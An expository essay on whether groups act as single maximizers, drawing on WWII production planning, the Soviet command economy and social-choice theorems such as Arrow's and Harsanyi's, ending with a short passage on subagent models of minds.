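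Fuller counts of what the services wanted came to about $60 billion. Industry produced about 10 percent more than the economists had estimated, but still far less than the services wanted. The Army's supply program for 1942 fell from $62 billion in February to $38 billion in May, rose to $40 billion in September, and ended at $31 billion in November, roughly what the factories delivered.

An impossible production target can reduce useful output, even if it makes people try harder. Suppose a landing force needs one set of tanks and one set of landing craft, and factories can make 100 sets a year in all. If the plan demands 100 of each, and tanks are easier to build, the factories might finish 80 sets of tanks and 20 of landing craft, enough for 20 landing forces. A plan for 50 of each would equip 50. Nathan's committee found this pattern in the real program, where easy items were well ahead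 of schedule and the harder items needed with them were far behind.

On October 6, Nathan told the board that the $115 billion program for 1943 was impossible. General Brehon Somervell, the Army's chief supply officer, had wanted the board to reject and suppress the economists' findings, according to the Hoover Institution's *Jim Lacey. Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a review of a book about the dispute. The board accepted the findings, and Nelson, with Roosevelt's backing, asked the military chiefs to revise their program.

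This part of the dispute was about facts more than goals. Somervell and Nathan both wanted to win the war but disagreed about how much the economy could make. In principle, a good estimate could settle that disagreement. Bendor and Hammond warned against mistaking this kind of confusion for a conflict of aims.

Other findings are harder to explain this way. *Full Tide of War* describes officers who tried in 1942 to finish equipment that would have sat in storage for two years, using steel and valves that other programs needed for the 1943 campaign in Africa. Some shipyards held steel they could not use for 18 months, while the Navy urgently needed escort vessels to fight submarines. Few supply officers knew or cared about any program except their own, which the book attributes to "short-sighted overloyalty". These officers wanted victory too, but their jobs required them to deliver particular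 goods by particular dates.

### Allotting steel, copper and aluminum

Ferdinand Eberstadt, a vice chairman of the board, announced the Controlled Materials Plan on November 2, 1942, and it took full effect the following July. It replaced the queue with rations of three metals that almost every weapon needed:

1. Twelve claimants, including the Army, the Navy and the Maritime Commission (which built merchant ships), stated how much steel, copper and aluminum their programs required.
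2. A Requirements Committee, which Eberstadt chaired, divided the expected supply among them.
3. Each claimant divided its allotment among its main contractors.
4. Each contractor passed part of its allotment on to its subcontractors.

Unlike ratings, allotments have to add up to the supply. Suppose the Navy receives 300,000 tons of steel for the quarter and wants 250,000 for destroyers and 150,000 for landing craft. Under the old system, it could place both orders with top ratings and hope that somebody else went without. Under the plan, an admiral had to cut 100,000 tons from the two programs.

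The plan thus pushed each claimant toward consistent trade-offs among its own programs, but it did less to make trade-offs consistent between claimants. An agent maximizing a single goal would move steel between the Army and the Navy until the last ton did equal good in either place. The committee had claims, arguments and expert advice, but no measure of how much good a ton of steel did, and claimants still tended to inflate their needs.

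The plan also left out components such as valves, motors and pumps. In early 1943 escort vessels, aviation gasoline plants and synthetic rubber factories all competed for them. Time reported that William Jeffers, who ran the rubber program, had to make do with 43.6 percent of what he wanted. By then Eberstadt controlled materials and another vice chairman, Charles Wilson, controlled production schedules. Their responsibilities overlapped so much that they fought over the board's industry divisions. Meanwhile, Nelson was resisting demands from the Army and Navy to abolish the board. *Production in U.S. Hampered by Divided Control*, a newspaper cable, quotes him as saying, "I am fighting for my life."

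The rivalry extended beyond the services. About 20 federal agencies had some interest in petroleum, and Harold Ickes, the secretary of the interior, wanted most of their powers over it. The War Production Board and the military departments wanted to put the oil agency inside the board. Ickes reportedly accepted the logic but refused to join while Nelson, with whom he did not get along, was its chairman. Agreeing on an order took four months. Senator Harry Truman's investigating committee still complained of a lack of unity in early 1943, according to the Institute for National Strategic Studies' *The Office of War Mobilization (and Reconversion)* (1996). In May Roosevelt created the Office of War Mobilization to settle disputes among the agencies.

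### Ships or tanks?

Even perfectly selfless officials would have found it hard to turn the goal of winning the war into production targets in tons. Tanks were useless to the United States unless ships could carry them to a battlefield. The Planning Committee heard that each soldier sent abroad in the First World War had needed 7.9 tons of cargo space for equipment and supplies, and that Somervell assumed at least 10 tons for the Second. At 10 tons per soldier, the roughly 8 million tons of merchant ships planned for 1942 would support about 800,000 soldiers overseas, even if submarines sank none of the ships and assuming both figures use the same kind of ton. The committee asked whether it made sense to equip a very large ground army that the country could not transport.

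This kind of calculation rules out some wasteful plans. It doesn't choose between a large army with many transports and a smaller one with more bombers, because both plans can be balanced. To choose, someone has to estimate how much each plan would help win the war. If *s* tons of steel go to ships and *t* to tanks, and *W(s, t)* is the chance of victory, the best division of a fixed supply is one where

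*∂W/∂s = ∂W/∂t*

so that one more ton would add as much to the chance of victory in either use. But nobody could observe *W*. An admiral and a general could want the same thing and still offer very different estimates, each drawing on his own service's experience and each favorable to his own service's budget.

The goal of victory also doesn't determine which way of winning is best. Suppose one plan has a 97 percent chance of winning, takes three years and kills 300,000 of the country's soldiers, while another has the same chance, takes four years and kills 200,000. Both plans serve the goal of winning equally well, so the government still has to decide how many lives a year of war is worth. It might also care which enemy surrenders first, or how much of Europe the Soviet army occupies at the end.

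Richer coalitions could win in more ways. Harrison argues that the degree of mobilization mattered less to the United States and Britain, because their combined resources were so much greater than their enemies' in the west and the Pacific. They could have won with many mixtures of ships, tanks and aircraft. The Soviet Union and Germany were more evenly matched, and Harrison thinks Germany would have won if it had devoted 60 percent of its output to the war and the Soviets only 30 percent. A firm in a fiercely competitive market is in a similar position to those two states, with little left over to spend on anything but survival.

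### The German "armaments miracle"

Hitler made his architect, Albert Speer, armaments minister in February 1942. German arms production then rose steeply for more than two years despite heavy bombing, and admirers called this a miracle. On the older account, the Nazi Party's interests and bureaucratic infighting had kept the economy half idle until military danger and Speer's leadership forced everyone to work toward the same goal.

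This account has not held up well. Germany already devoted 52 percent of its national income to the war in 1941, about the same as Britain. Harrison, relying on work by the historian Richard Overy, concludes that the slack was inside military industry, not in household consumption. German firms built weapons in small batches with skilled workers and kept changing the designs. They began to adopt mass production only in 1942 and 1943.

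Harrison's production figures allow a rough check on the timing.

| German output (thousands) | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks and self-propelled guns | 2.2 | 3.8 | 6.2 | 10.7 | 18.3 |
| Artillery and other guns | 6 | 22 | 41 | 74 | 148 |
| Combat aircraft | 6.6 | 8.4 | 11.6 | 19.3 | 34.1 |
| Rifles and carbines | 1,352 | 1,359 | 1,370 | 2,275 | 2,856 |

Tank output grew by between 60 and 75 percent every year, before and after Speer's appointment. (The 1940 figure includes armored cars.) Gun output grew by at least 80 percent every year. Aircraft and rifle output fits the idea of a miracle better because it grew much faster after 1942, but Speer did not take over aircraft production from the Air Ministry until 1944. Counting units also understates the later growth in tank production, because a Panther weighed twice as much as the older Panzer III, and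 a switch from bombers to small fighters would inflate the aircraft figures.

Between 1942 and 1943, German military spending rose by about 14 percent in real terms, but tank output rose by 73 percent and aircraft output by 66 percent. Unless the government shifted a lot of money to weapons from other military uses, most of the increase must have come from making more with the same resources. This is evidence that Germany reduced waste, but not that its officials' goals changed, because the air force, the army and Speer's ministry could all become better at making weapons without agreeing on which ones Germany needed most.

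### Two services, two air forces

Japan's armed services were further from a single goal than America's. The army and the navy each had its own air force and ordered its own aircraft from firms that depended on the same scarce aluminum. Their chiefs of staff answered directly to the emperor, so a prime minister could not simply overrule them. In November 1943, nearly two years into the Pacific war, the government created a Ministry of Munitions largely to bring aircraft production under one authority, though the services kept competing for its output.

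The broad direction of Japan's production still fits a country fighting an ocean war. Between 1942 and 1944, its output of combat aircraft rose from 6,300 to 21,000 and its output of major warships from 68 to 248, while tank production fell from 1,200 to 400. The army must have lost some arguments or realized that tanks were of little use on Pacific islands.

It is hard to say how much the rivalry reduced Japan's output. Harrison blames the blockade above all. A Danny Reviews summary of a chapter by Akira Hara likewise gives materials as the main constraint until 1941 and shipping after that. But rivalry could also waste a lot of shipping, because the army, the navy and the civilian economy each had a separate pool of merchant ships. A ship in the army's pool could sail home half empty past a port where ore was waiting for civilian factories. Better coordination would have let the ships carry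 somewhat more cargo, but it would not have stopped American submarines from sinking them.

### Why people went along

A shared threat explains much of the convergence. The American share nearly tripled, from 11 to 31 percent, in the first full year after the attack on Pearl Harbor. It also helped that officials could count what they wanted. Nathan's economists could add up tons of steel and numbers of aircraft and prove to a general that his program would not fit within what the economy could produce. But officials paid most attention to what they counted. Allied operations suffered badly from a shortage of landing craft, one of many planning failures described in Alexander Field's book on American mobilization, according to a blog post at Econlib. Field also argues that mobilization lowered the productivity of the American economy, contrary to the usual view.

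Governments also needed people to accept less for themselves. Americans accepted rationing of gasoline from late 1942, and then of shoes, meat and processed food, on the understanding that it would end with the war. *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II* (2001) lists the degree of popular commitment among the influences on the size of the armed forces, along with the nature of the threat, the heavy use of equipment and the need to supply allies. The Soviet government relied heavily on coercion to make people accept less. Harrison lists coercion first among the things that held the economy together, ahead of leadership, national feeling and a food system that prevented farmers from withholding grain from the towns.

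Workers, firms and farmers who gave this kind of consent still wanted higher wages, profits and prices, but they agreed to postpone some of those demands. In return, the government had to preserve a tolerable standard of living and promise that the postponement would end.

### After the victory

Americans dismantled the arrangement within about a year. The Controlled Materials Plan stopped with the war, the War Production Board closed in November 1945, and most of the 11 million people in the armed forces had gone home by the end of 1946. The speed worried some officials. According to Phenomenal World's *Pragmatic Prices* (2022), the sudden lifting of controls after the First World War had led to a sharp boom and bust, which policymakers in the Second took as a warning. Britain moved more slowly and did not end food rationing until 1954.

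Some wartime institutions lasted because they served aims that people had outside the war. Hara traces parts of Japan's postwar system of wages, health insurance and company organization to the war, and Harrison notes that Britain's wartime experience encouraged universal health care and social insurance.

The American armed services went back to fighting over money as soon as their budgets shrank. In 1949, four years after winning World War II together, they argued in Congress over the B-36 bomber.

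## Did the Soviet command economy maximize anything?

In a command economy, a central authority, not prices, decides most of what people produce and who receives it. The Soviet Union had one for about sixty years, and the United States had something close to one for about three years during the Second World War. *Allocation under Dictatorship* (Gregory and Harrison 2005), a survey of research in the Soviet archives since 1991, concludes that Joseph Stalin had his way on every matter from about 1932 until he died in 1953. If any state pursued a single goal in peacetime, Stalin's is a strong candidate.

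### Making a plan

Soviet planners used longer plans, usually for five years, to divide investment among sectors, according to Merchants and Mechanics' *An Economic History of Russia* (2017). They used yearly and quarterly plans to set output targets and supplies for ministries and their factories.

The planners' main tool was the material balance. For each important good, they listed the expected sources (production, imports and stocks) and the expected uses, and tried to make the two totals equal. Suppose planners expect to have 10 million tons of steel and the ministries ask for 12 million. Planners can refuse some requests or raise the steel production target by 2 million tons. But if making a ton of steel takes a ton of coal, and mining a ton of coal uses up 0.05 tons of steel, the extra steel requires 2 million tons of coal, which requires another 100,000 tons of steel, and so on, so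 the target has to rise by about 2.1 million tons. With thousands of goods, each change affects many others.

In practice the center planned much less than this. In the 1930s the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, consistently set three targets, for the investment budget, grain collections and foreign exchange. In the early 1930s, the most detailed balances of Gosplan, the state planning agency, covered only 30 raw materials, eight energy sources and four types of machinery. Ministries bargained with Gosplan over their targets and supplies, then divided them among their factories. The factories had to find suppliers and negotiate contracts.

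The bargaining continued even after plans were approved. Researchers have found only one finalized annual plan in the ministries' archives, for light industry in 1939. Every other plan was a draft that almost any superior could change. In early 1933, after one of its committees had approved a plan for distributing vehicles, the Politburo tripled the Kazakh party committee's allocation and reserved 90 percent of the vehicles for the bodies that controlled farming. The minister of aviation complained in 1946, "It is better to have one plan than to change it twenty times."

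The plan is therefore a poor guide to what the Soviet state was trying to do. Scholars have had to infer its goal from the leaders' speeches, the investments they favored and what they gave up when their aims conflicted.

### Growth or weapons?

Most Western economists thought Soviet rulers mainly wanted growth in total output, whatever it consisted of. Kontorovich and Wein (2009), in *What did the Soviet Rulers Maximise?*, object that this goal would have been irrational, since output is useful only as a means to something else, such as consumption or power. They argue that the main objective was military might.

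The argument from irrationality is weak by itself, because a ruler could be proud of large production figures, much as a manager can want market share beyond what it adds to profit. The historical evidence is stronger. *The Preobrazhenskii-Feldman Myth and the Soviet Industrialization* (Kontorovich 2013) quotes the party's December 1927 instructions for the first five-year plan. The first instruction told planners to prepare for a possible attack and pay maximum attention to the industries that mattered most for defense. Instructions about consumption and the rate of growth followed.

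The party adopted its policy of favoring heavy industry, such as steel and machinery, nearly a year before the Gosplan employee Grigory Feldman published his mathematical model of growth in November 1928. Economists had explained the policy as a way to speed up growth and traced it partly to that model. Governments preparing for war elsewhere also favored heavy industry, without using Feldman's model. In Japan, the output of producer goods rose by 83 percent between 1930 and 1936, while the output of consumer goods rose by only 33 percent. Temin, in *Soviet and Nazi economic planning*, likewise found Soviet planning in the 1930s closer to military mobilization than to a socialist version of a market.

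This evidence has limits, because steel serves both growth and war, and a leader who demands sacrifices has a reason to talk about foreign enemies. Stalin also gave the building of socialism as a reason for industrialization. (Kontorovich replies that Stalin could declare socialism built whenever he liked by changing its definition, whereas he could not define his way to an aircraft engine.)

Growth and military strength are easier to tell apart as goals when they conflict. Allen's *The rise and decline of the Soviet economy* attributes the slowdown after about 1970 partly to the diversion of research and development to the military. If the rulers understood that this slowed growth, they valued weapons more than growth, at least at the margin. But even Stalin didn't accept every proposal for a stronger army. He resisted Marshal Mikhail Tukhachevsky's attempts to use plans for a mechanized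 mass army to win the military a role in running the defense industry. In 1937 he had Tukhachevsky shot and then purged the officer corps, although he expected war.

### How little could workers live on?

Gregory and Harrison think Stalin tried to maximize the surplus, meaning output minus consumption, and spent it first on investment unless war was near. If he cut consumption too far, output would fall, because workers would slow down, stay away or strike. In their model, workers make no effort below some minimum wage and do their best at a wage they consider fair.

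For illustration, suppose the minimum is 20 billion rubles of goods a year for all workers together, the fair wage is 60 billion, and workers doing their best produce 100 billion. If *W* is the wage bill, let output between those two wages be

*Q = 100 · [1 − ((60 − W)/40)²]*

| Wages (billion rubles) | Output | Surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | 36 | 8 |
| 44 | 84 | 40 |
| 52 | 96 | 44 |
| 60 | 100 | 40 |
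| 76 | 100 | 24 |

The surplus is largest when the ruler pays 52 billion in wages, a little below the fair wage. He loses 20 billion of surplus if he pays 24 billion too much, but loses 36 billion and may face a revolt if he pays too little by the same amount.

The model would explain why a ruler obsessed with building factories spent so much time on consumer goods. Consumer supplies were among the most frequent items on the Politburo's agenda, and Stalin personally sent goods to cities where productivity was falling. The model also fits the Politburo's decisions to cut investment voluntarily in 1933 and 1937. But Gregory and Harrison acknowledge that these facts would also fit a ruler whose preferences kept changing. They reject this on the grounds that Stalin was patient and calculating. That is a reasonable guess about his character, but it doesn't test the model.

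Kontorovich counts them among those who treat investment as the goal, which he considers another form of growth for its own sake. The model and the military explanation are closer than this suggests, since a surplus can pay for tank factories as well as canals. The model describes how Stalin obtained resources, and the military explanation covers what he wanted most of them for.

### Staying in power

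Stalin sometimes gave up output for political security. His Great Terror of 1937–38 was meant to remove people who might turn against the regime in a war. It also removed a generation of skilled managers and engineers, and Soviet leaders saw that the Terror reduced productivity. Davies, Harrison and colleagues (2018), in *The Soviet economy*, found almost no growth in output per person from 1937 to 1939, after rapid growth over the previous five years.

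The labor camps are clearer evidence, because the war scare can't explain them. By the late 1940s, camp officials had concluded that prisoners produced no surplus and proposed releasing all but the most dangerous, but Stalin would not accept this. Within three months of Stalin's death, the security chief Lavrenty Beria had released one and a half million people, 60 percent of the camps' inmates.

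Stalin may also have used resources to reward supporters. Valery Lazarev and Paul Gregory studied requests for vehicles from the Politburo's reserve in 1932 and 1933. They classified the arguments for each request as economic, such as a note from Gosplan that the plan depended on the vehicles, or political, such as support from a powerful patron. Only the political arguments helped predict approval. But this reserve was separate from the ordinary allocation of vehicles, and the regime was more fragile then than it later became.

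Another possibility is that policy was a balance among interest groups. The Politburo agreed on general strategy after 1930, but its members fought for their own departments. Sergo Ordzhonikidze led the campaign against disloyal managers as head of the party's control commission, then defended them as minister of heavy industry. Lazar Kaganovich defended the general interest while he oversaw transport for the party, then demanded more rails and investment as soon as he became transport minister. Both cases support Allison's saying that where officials stand depends on where they sit better than the Cuban crisis does, because the same men changed their positions when they changed jobs.

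Stalin fought this tendency and complained that it turned the party into "a conglomerate of branch groups". His aims were therefore more unified than those of the officials below him, but he apparently still had several. Gregory and Harrison could not measure how much investment he used to buy loyalty, even with access to nearly all the official documents. Military power is the best single explanation of what the economy was for, but it doesn't explain the choices he made when he felt his rule was at risk.

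### The penalty for a good year

Stalin's ministers and managers also had their own motives in responding to his orders. Planners usually set a factory's new target a little above its latest result, which produced the ratchet effect that later appeared in English hospitals. *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (Weitzman 1980) models a manager who weighs a higher reward now against more ambitious targets later. The bonus for meeting the target was 40 to 60 percent of a manager's monthly salary, according to the encyclopedia entry *Ratchet Effect*.

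Suppose a factory can make 110 pumps a year and has a target of 100. The manager gets a bonus of 500 rubles for meeting the target and 20 more for each extra pump, and next year's target is always this year's output plus two. If he makes 110 pumps, he gets 700 rubles, but the target rises to 112 and he never earns another bonus. If he makes exactly the target each year, he gets 500 rubles a year for six years, or 3,000, before the target passes what the factory can make.

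Keren, Miller and Thornton found in *The Ratchet* that raising a factory's target after a year of high output usually, but not always, keeps production below capacity. For example, a manager who expects to move to another factory next year has less reason to hold back output, because his successor will inherit the higher target.

Ministries, too, knowingly understated what their factories could produce. In the 1930s they often proposed modest targets to Gosplan while quietly giving their own factories harder ones. Firms also exaggerated the supplies they needed. A supply official in heavy industry discovered that factories had fulfilled 102 percent of their production programs with only 40 percent of the supplies they had requested. The figures for the previous year were 103 percent and 40 percent.

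### Expecting a rescue

The Hungarian economist János Kornai coined the term "soft budget constraint" for a firm's expectation that the state will cover its losses. A firm that expects a bailout has little reason to economize. The state might prefer to let wasteful firms fail, but it can't convince them that it will.

Suppose an aircraft project will cost 100 million rubles in two equal installments and produce something worth 80 million. No ministry that knew this would start it. But once the first 50 million has been spent, another 50 million buys something worth 80 million, so the ministry pays. The designer can foresee this, so he has an incentive to promise at the start that the project will cost only 60 million.

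Soviet officials repeatedly refinanced unsuccessful work on steam-powered bombers. Ordinary factories failed to pay each other, and the state bank eventually covered the debts. Managers had to lobby for these rescues, and their superiors could demote or punish them even if the factory stayed open.

Ordzhonikidze tried to make firms responsible for their own finances. In 1931 he warned managers that if they failed to deliver, neither the buyer nor the bank would pay them. At the end of 1932 he canceled the central supply plans for equipment in the iron, steel, coal and oil industries and told producers and buyers to make their own arrangements. Buyers, who did not have to worry much about cost, tried to place hugely inflated orders. By the spring of 1933 the Politburo had prompted the dismissal of the most radical reformers.

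Soft budgets partly served the rulers' aims. Allen attributes most of the growth of the 1930s to soft budgets and investment in heavy industry. Because the state covered their losses, firms could keep raising output to meet their quotas when firms that had to cover their own costs would have stopped expanding.

### Aircraft by the ruble

Because most factories made many different products, planners added up their output in rubles at fixed prices. In 1934 the managers of an aircraft factory were reprimanded for poor-quality work and, days later, rewarded for fulfilling the plan as measured in rubles.

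Measuring output in rubles also gave factories a reason to raise prices. If the plan required 100 engines at 10,000 rubles each, a factory that persuaded the buyer to pay 12,500 could deliver 80 and still report a million rubles of output. Existing products had official prices, which were often out of date or ignored, but a new model needed a new price, so changing the design was a convenient way to get a higher one. Most of the illegal dealing that Gregory and Harrison describe was meant to help factories fulfill their plans with less effort, not to enrich managers. Nearly every factory could therefore meet its target while the state got fewer engines than planned.

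### Defense comes first

Defense priority was mainly a rule that defense orders went first. The minister of heavy industry told his factories to fill every defense order exactly on schedule. The army's complaints also carried weight because the defense minister sat on the Politburo.

But the rule was also useful to people with other aims. In 1935, military shipbuilders ignored orders from the highest state authority, saying that the orders interfered with military objectives. Defense suppliers refused to tell the defense ministry what its own weapons cost, claiming that the information was too secret. As with American priority ratings during the war, the rule worked only if few orders had priority. It ranked a tank above a tractor but did not set how many tractors a tank was worth.

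Stalin didn't want the arrangement to work too smoothly either. He encouraged rivalry between the army and the industrialists who supplied it, who might otherwise have become allies with a common interest in larger military budgets.

### What the center couldn't know

The economist Friedrich Hayek's argument about knowledge implies that Soviet planners would have struggled even if every manager had been loyal and honest and Stalin had wanted only military strength. The information they needed was scattered among millions of people and kept changing. A foreman knows which lathe is idle this week, and an engineer knows that aluminum can replace copper in one part but not in another.

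If copper becomes scarce in a market, its price rises, and each user decides whether to manage with less. Nobody has to know why it is scarce or what everyone else uses it for. A planner who is 1,000 tons short has the same problem as the American officials who divided up steel during the war. He can't work out from the goal of military strength how much a ton is worth in each use.

Gregory and Harrison think the archives support Hayek. The Politburo made between 2,300 and 3,500 recorded decisions a year in the 1930s, some of them about vegetable prices in Moscow. A single meeting in March 1932 had 171 items on its agenda. A special commission that included the head of Gosplan had to meet just to cut timber supplies by a fraction of one percent of output. Below that level, a supply official explained that his office would give one branch 100 units and another 90, then reverse the amounts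 the next quarter to see what happened.

The Soviet system survived the German invasion and built nuclear weapons despite its planners' ignorance. Leaders concentrated their limited attention on military projects and watched what foreign countries were building. Once the Americans had shown that a bomb worked, Soviet planners did not have to find out whether it was worth trying. This approach helped much less in deciding which of several thousand factories should get the next truck.

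Soviet officials came to decide who got vehicles largely by habit. When factories began producing vehicles in quantity in 1932, Gosplan, the producer and the Politburo's commission disagreed sharply about how to distribute them. By the third quarter of 1933, the correlations among their distribution plans had risen above 95 percent, although their aims still differed. The plans converged because everyone had come to expect the next allocation to start from the first, which had been essentially random.

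## Under what conditions does a group act as one maximizer?

The Soviet vehicle plans converged without any agreement on aims, and a whole firm or government could in principle also behave as if it had one objective that none of its members holds. Economists have proved several theorems about when a single objective could account for a group's choices, taking each member's wishes as given.

### Voting in circles

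Suppose a company has $10 million to spend, and three directors decide by majority vote whether to build a factory, pay a dividend or pay off debt.

| Director | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Factory | Dividend | Debt |
| Ben | Dividend | Debt | Factory |
| Cho | Debt | Factory | Dividend |

On a board of three directors, Ann and Cho prefer building a factory to paying a dividend, Ann and Ben prefer the dividend to paying off debt, and Ben and Cho prefer paying off debt to the factory. Each director's preferences are consistent, but the board's majority preferences form a cycle. If each change of plan costs $10,000 in fees and a majority thinks each change is worth the fee, three votes return the board to its original plan and leave the company $30,000 poorer. If the board votes only twice, the chair can decide the outcome by choosing the order. She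 can get the factory by having the board vote first between the dividend and the debt, then between the winner and the factory.

Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, trace this paradox back to Condorcet, who described it in 1785. Around 1950 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that other ways of combining rankings do no better. His theorem applies when there are at least three options and members may rank them in any order. It asks for a rule that meets three requirements:

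- The rule always produces a complete group ranking without circles.
- If every member prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two.

Only one kind of rule meets all three, and it makes one member a dictator whose preferences the group always follows.

A group can avoid the theorem's conclusion if its members disagree in an orderly way. If directors vote only on the size of the dividend, and each prefers amounts closer to her own favorite, the middle director's favorite beats every other amount, and the board acts as she would. This generally fails when the options differ in more than one respect, a result Jackson and Yariv credit to Plott and McKelvey. A firm that voted on Cyert and March's five goals at once would probably have no such middle member.

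### Adding up what members want

Arrow's rules use only the order in which members rank the options. A group can do more if it also takes account of how strongly they feel. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about such groups. He assumed that each member maximizes expected utility, that the group does too, that everyone uses the same probabilities, and that the group is indifferent between two options whenever all its members are. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities:

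*U<sub>group</sub> = w<sub>1</sub>U<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>U<sub>2</sub> + … + w<sub>n</sub>U<sub>n</sub>* (plus a constant)

Suppose the umbrella company's sales manager loses three units of utility for each day of delay, and the production manager loses one unit for each $1,000 of extra cost. If the firm weights them equally, it should always pay up to $3,000 to save a day. But it paid $6,000 per day saved in April and accepted a day's delay to save $2,000 in October. It behaved as if the sales manager's weight was twice the production manager's in the spring and two-thirds of it in the fall, whereas a maximizer would have kept the weights fixed.

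Harsanyi's theorem assumes that the group is a maximizer, so it can't be evidence that groups become maximizers. It describes what a group's single objective would have to look like if the group respects its members' wishes. It doesn't determine how much weight each member's utility gets, so the members would have to settle that some other way.

A group may also fail to act as one maximizer when its members disagree about probabilities. Suppose a firm's sales manager expects the umbrella market to grow and its production manager expects it to shrink. Jackson and Yariv cite work by Philippe Mongin showing that, under some further conditions, a group cannot combine such conflicting beliefs into one set of probabilities. The firm then has no expected utility of its own to maximize, even if both managers want only profit.

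### Sharing a risk

In 1968 the economist Robert Wilson studied groups that share the gains and losses from risky decisions. If the members agree on the probabilities and divide the money efficiently, with fixed weights on their utilities, the group maximizes the expected value of one utility function of its total payoff. In some cases the members also agree on every decision.

For example, two business partners might each have the utility function *u(x) = −e<sup>−x/T</sup>*, where *x* is the money she gains or loses and *T* is her tolerance for risk. (She will accept roughly an even chance of gaining *T* or losing half of *T*, but nothing much riskier.) One partner's *T* is $1 million and the other's is $3 million. A deal offers an even chance of gaining $4 million or losing $1.8 million. Neither partner would take it alone, but both would if they split it one to three, in proportion to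 their tolerances. When they split every deal this way, each partner ranks all possible deals exactly as a single person with a tolerance of $4 million would, so they never disagree about which deals to take.

If the partners disagree about the odds, they will also want to bet against each other. The probabilities that a group appears to hold then generally change with the amount at stake, so the group doesn't behave like one person. The partners in this example are an exception, because after making their bets they still act like one person, whose probability for each outcome is proportional to a weighted geometric average of the partners' probabilities.

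### Two discount factors

A group's preferences can also change as time passes, even if no member's do. Suppose one member has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5, and the group weights them equally. The group can give each member 10 units of utility now or 13 next period. Taking the 10 now is worth 10 + 10 = 20, and waiting is worth 13 × (0.9 + 0.5) = 18.2, so the group takes the 10.

Now suppose the group decides today between 10 units in period 10 and 13 units in period 11:

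- 10 in period 10: 10 × (0.9<sup>10</sup> + 0.5<sup>10</sup>) ≈ 3.5
- 13 in period 11: 13 × (0.9<sup>11</sup> + 0.5<sup>11</sup>) ≈ 4.1

The group plans to wait, but when period 10 arrives, it faces the original choice again and takes the 10. Each member alone would be consistent, since the patient one would always wait (0.9 × 13 = 11.7, which is more than 10) and the impatient one never would. The group reverses itself because the impatient member hardly cares about anything ten periods away, so the patient member's preference decides the plan. By period 10, the impatient member cares enough about the payoffs to change the group's choice.

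Jackson and Yariv proved that this problem is general. If members discount the future at different rates, any group utility function that respects unanimous preferences and is time consistent must follow a single member's preferences. Such differences are common. They cite an estimate from Canadian data that the wife of a 65-year-old man can expect to live about 50 percent longer than he can, which gives her more reason to save. Company directors also differ in age and in what else they own.

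In a laboratory test of the idea, people chose payments for others who had different discount factors. Three-quarters of these planners showed the present bias the theory predicts, and less than 2 percent were time consistent. Each planner decided alone, so the inconsistency came from trying to serve several people at once, not from disagreement among planners.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv's definition of consistency includes an extra requirement, that the group evaluate the future the same way at every date. A group can carry out its plans if it drops this requirement and lets its members' weights change. After *t* periods, the weight of a member with discount factor *β* has to be proportional to her starting weight times *β<sup>t</sup>*. In the example, the weights would start equal, but by period 10 the patient member would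 have 99.7 percent of the total. The group would then wait for the 13 as planned.

This may be fair. Millner and Heal imagine twin sisters who inherit a fortune. A planner splits it equally, and the impatient twin spends her half much faster. If the planner gave the sisters equal weight again ten years later, she would have to take money from the thrifty twin and give it to the spender. Keeping to the original split seems more reasonable. But when members share a decision instead of dividing money, consistency means that the impatient member's influence fades almost to nothing. She might accept this at the start, but in period 10, when she wants the 10 units and has almost no say, she will have a strong reason to break the agreement.

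### What shareholders can agree on

Shareholders can often avoid this conflict because they do not have to spend the firm's profits when the firm earns them. Suppose the amounts in the example are millions of dollars, the two members own a firm equally, and both can borrow and lend at 20 percent interest. If the firm waits, each owner gets $6.5 million next year. The impatient owner can borrow about $5.4 million against it today, more than the $5 million she would get if the firm took the money now. Both owners vote to wait, and they would make the same choice in any year.

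More generally, shareholders who differ in patience and attitude to risk will all want the firm to maximize its market value if some strong conditions hold. They must care about the firm only for the money it brings them, be able to trade at prices the firm's decisions do not affect, and be able to buy or sell whatever pattern of risk they want. Jensen's argument for market value as the single score depends on similar conditions.

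Hart and Zingales argue that these conditions often fail, because shareholders who care about what a company does cannot always use their dividends to undo it. Suppose the chemical company whose owners want a cleaner river can save $1 million by dumping waste in the river, and that cleaning it up would cost $5 million. If a clean river is worth $2 million to the owners together, they will give up the $1 million. If the cleanup cost only $500,000, they could let the firm dump the waste, pay for the cleanup and keep the difference, so maximizing value would be the best policy even for them. Owners can separate money from their other aims only when repairing the damage costs less than the firm gains by causing it.

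Once owners care about rivers, wages or politics, they will probably disagree about how much each matters. They may then have to vote, and if they vote on several such issues at once, they can end up in the same kind of cycle as the three directors.

### Why don't the members just make a deal?

The umbrella company's two managers could have agreed on a fixed price for a day of delay and shared the $20,000 this would have saved. According to the Coase theorem, named after the economist Ronald Coase, people who can bargain freely and enforce their agreements will capture all such gains. If the theorem applied everywhere, every group would pursue something like a weighted sum of its members' interests, with weights that reflect their bargaining power.

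Inside a firm, such a deal is hard to write and harder to enforce. A court will enforce the company's contract with a cloth supplier, but the sales manager cannot sue the production manager for switching models too seldom. The price for delay would also have to cover new models, sick workers, unusual orders and events nobody has foreseen. Economists call an agreement with such gaps an incomplete contract. In practice, the parties agree on who will decide cases the contract doesn't cover, as the departments do in Cyert and March's firm. Each manager then uses that authority partly for his or her own aims.

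The managers also have reasons to slant their figures. If neither can check the other's figures, they may fail to agree on a price even when many prices would leave both better off.

Daron Acemoglu, another economist, asked why there is no political Coase theorem, meaning why politicians and powerful groups do not bargain their way to efficient policies. Suppose a ruler's salt monopoly earns him $20 million a year and costs merchants $50 million. If the merchants paid him $35 million a year to abolish it, both sides would gain $15 million. But a ruler who can abolish the monopoly can also restore it after taking the payment, and if he gives up that power, the merchants have no reason to keep paying. Acemoglu argues that no higher authority holds people in power to their promises, so societies can remain stuck with policies that make everyone poorer. The allies of Svolik's dictators face the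 same problem.

This explains why a group can stay divided even though its members are intelligent and know that division wastes money. Better accounts would help the umbrella managers check each other's claims but would not make the ruler's promise more believable.

### The same argument about minds

Some AI researchers think of a mind as a group of smaller agents, or subagents, and disagree about whether bargaining would lead the subagents to one goal. John Wentworth argued in the essay *Why Subagents?* that an agent can avoid predictable losses without a utility function. A committee can do this if each member may veto any change.

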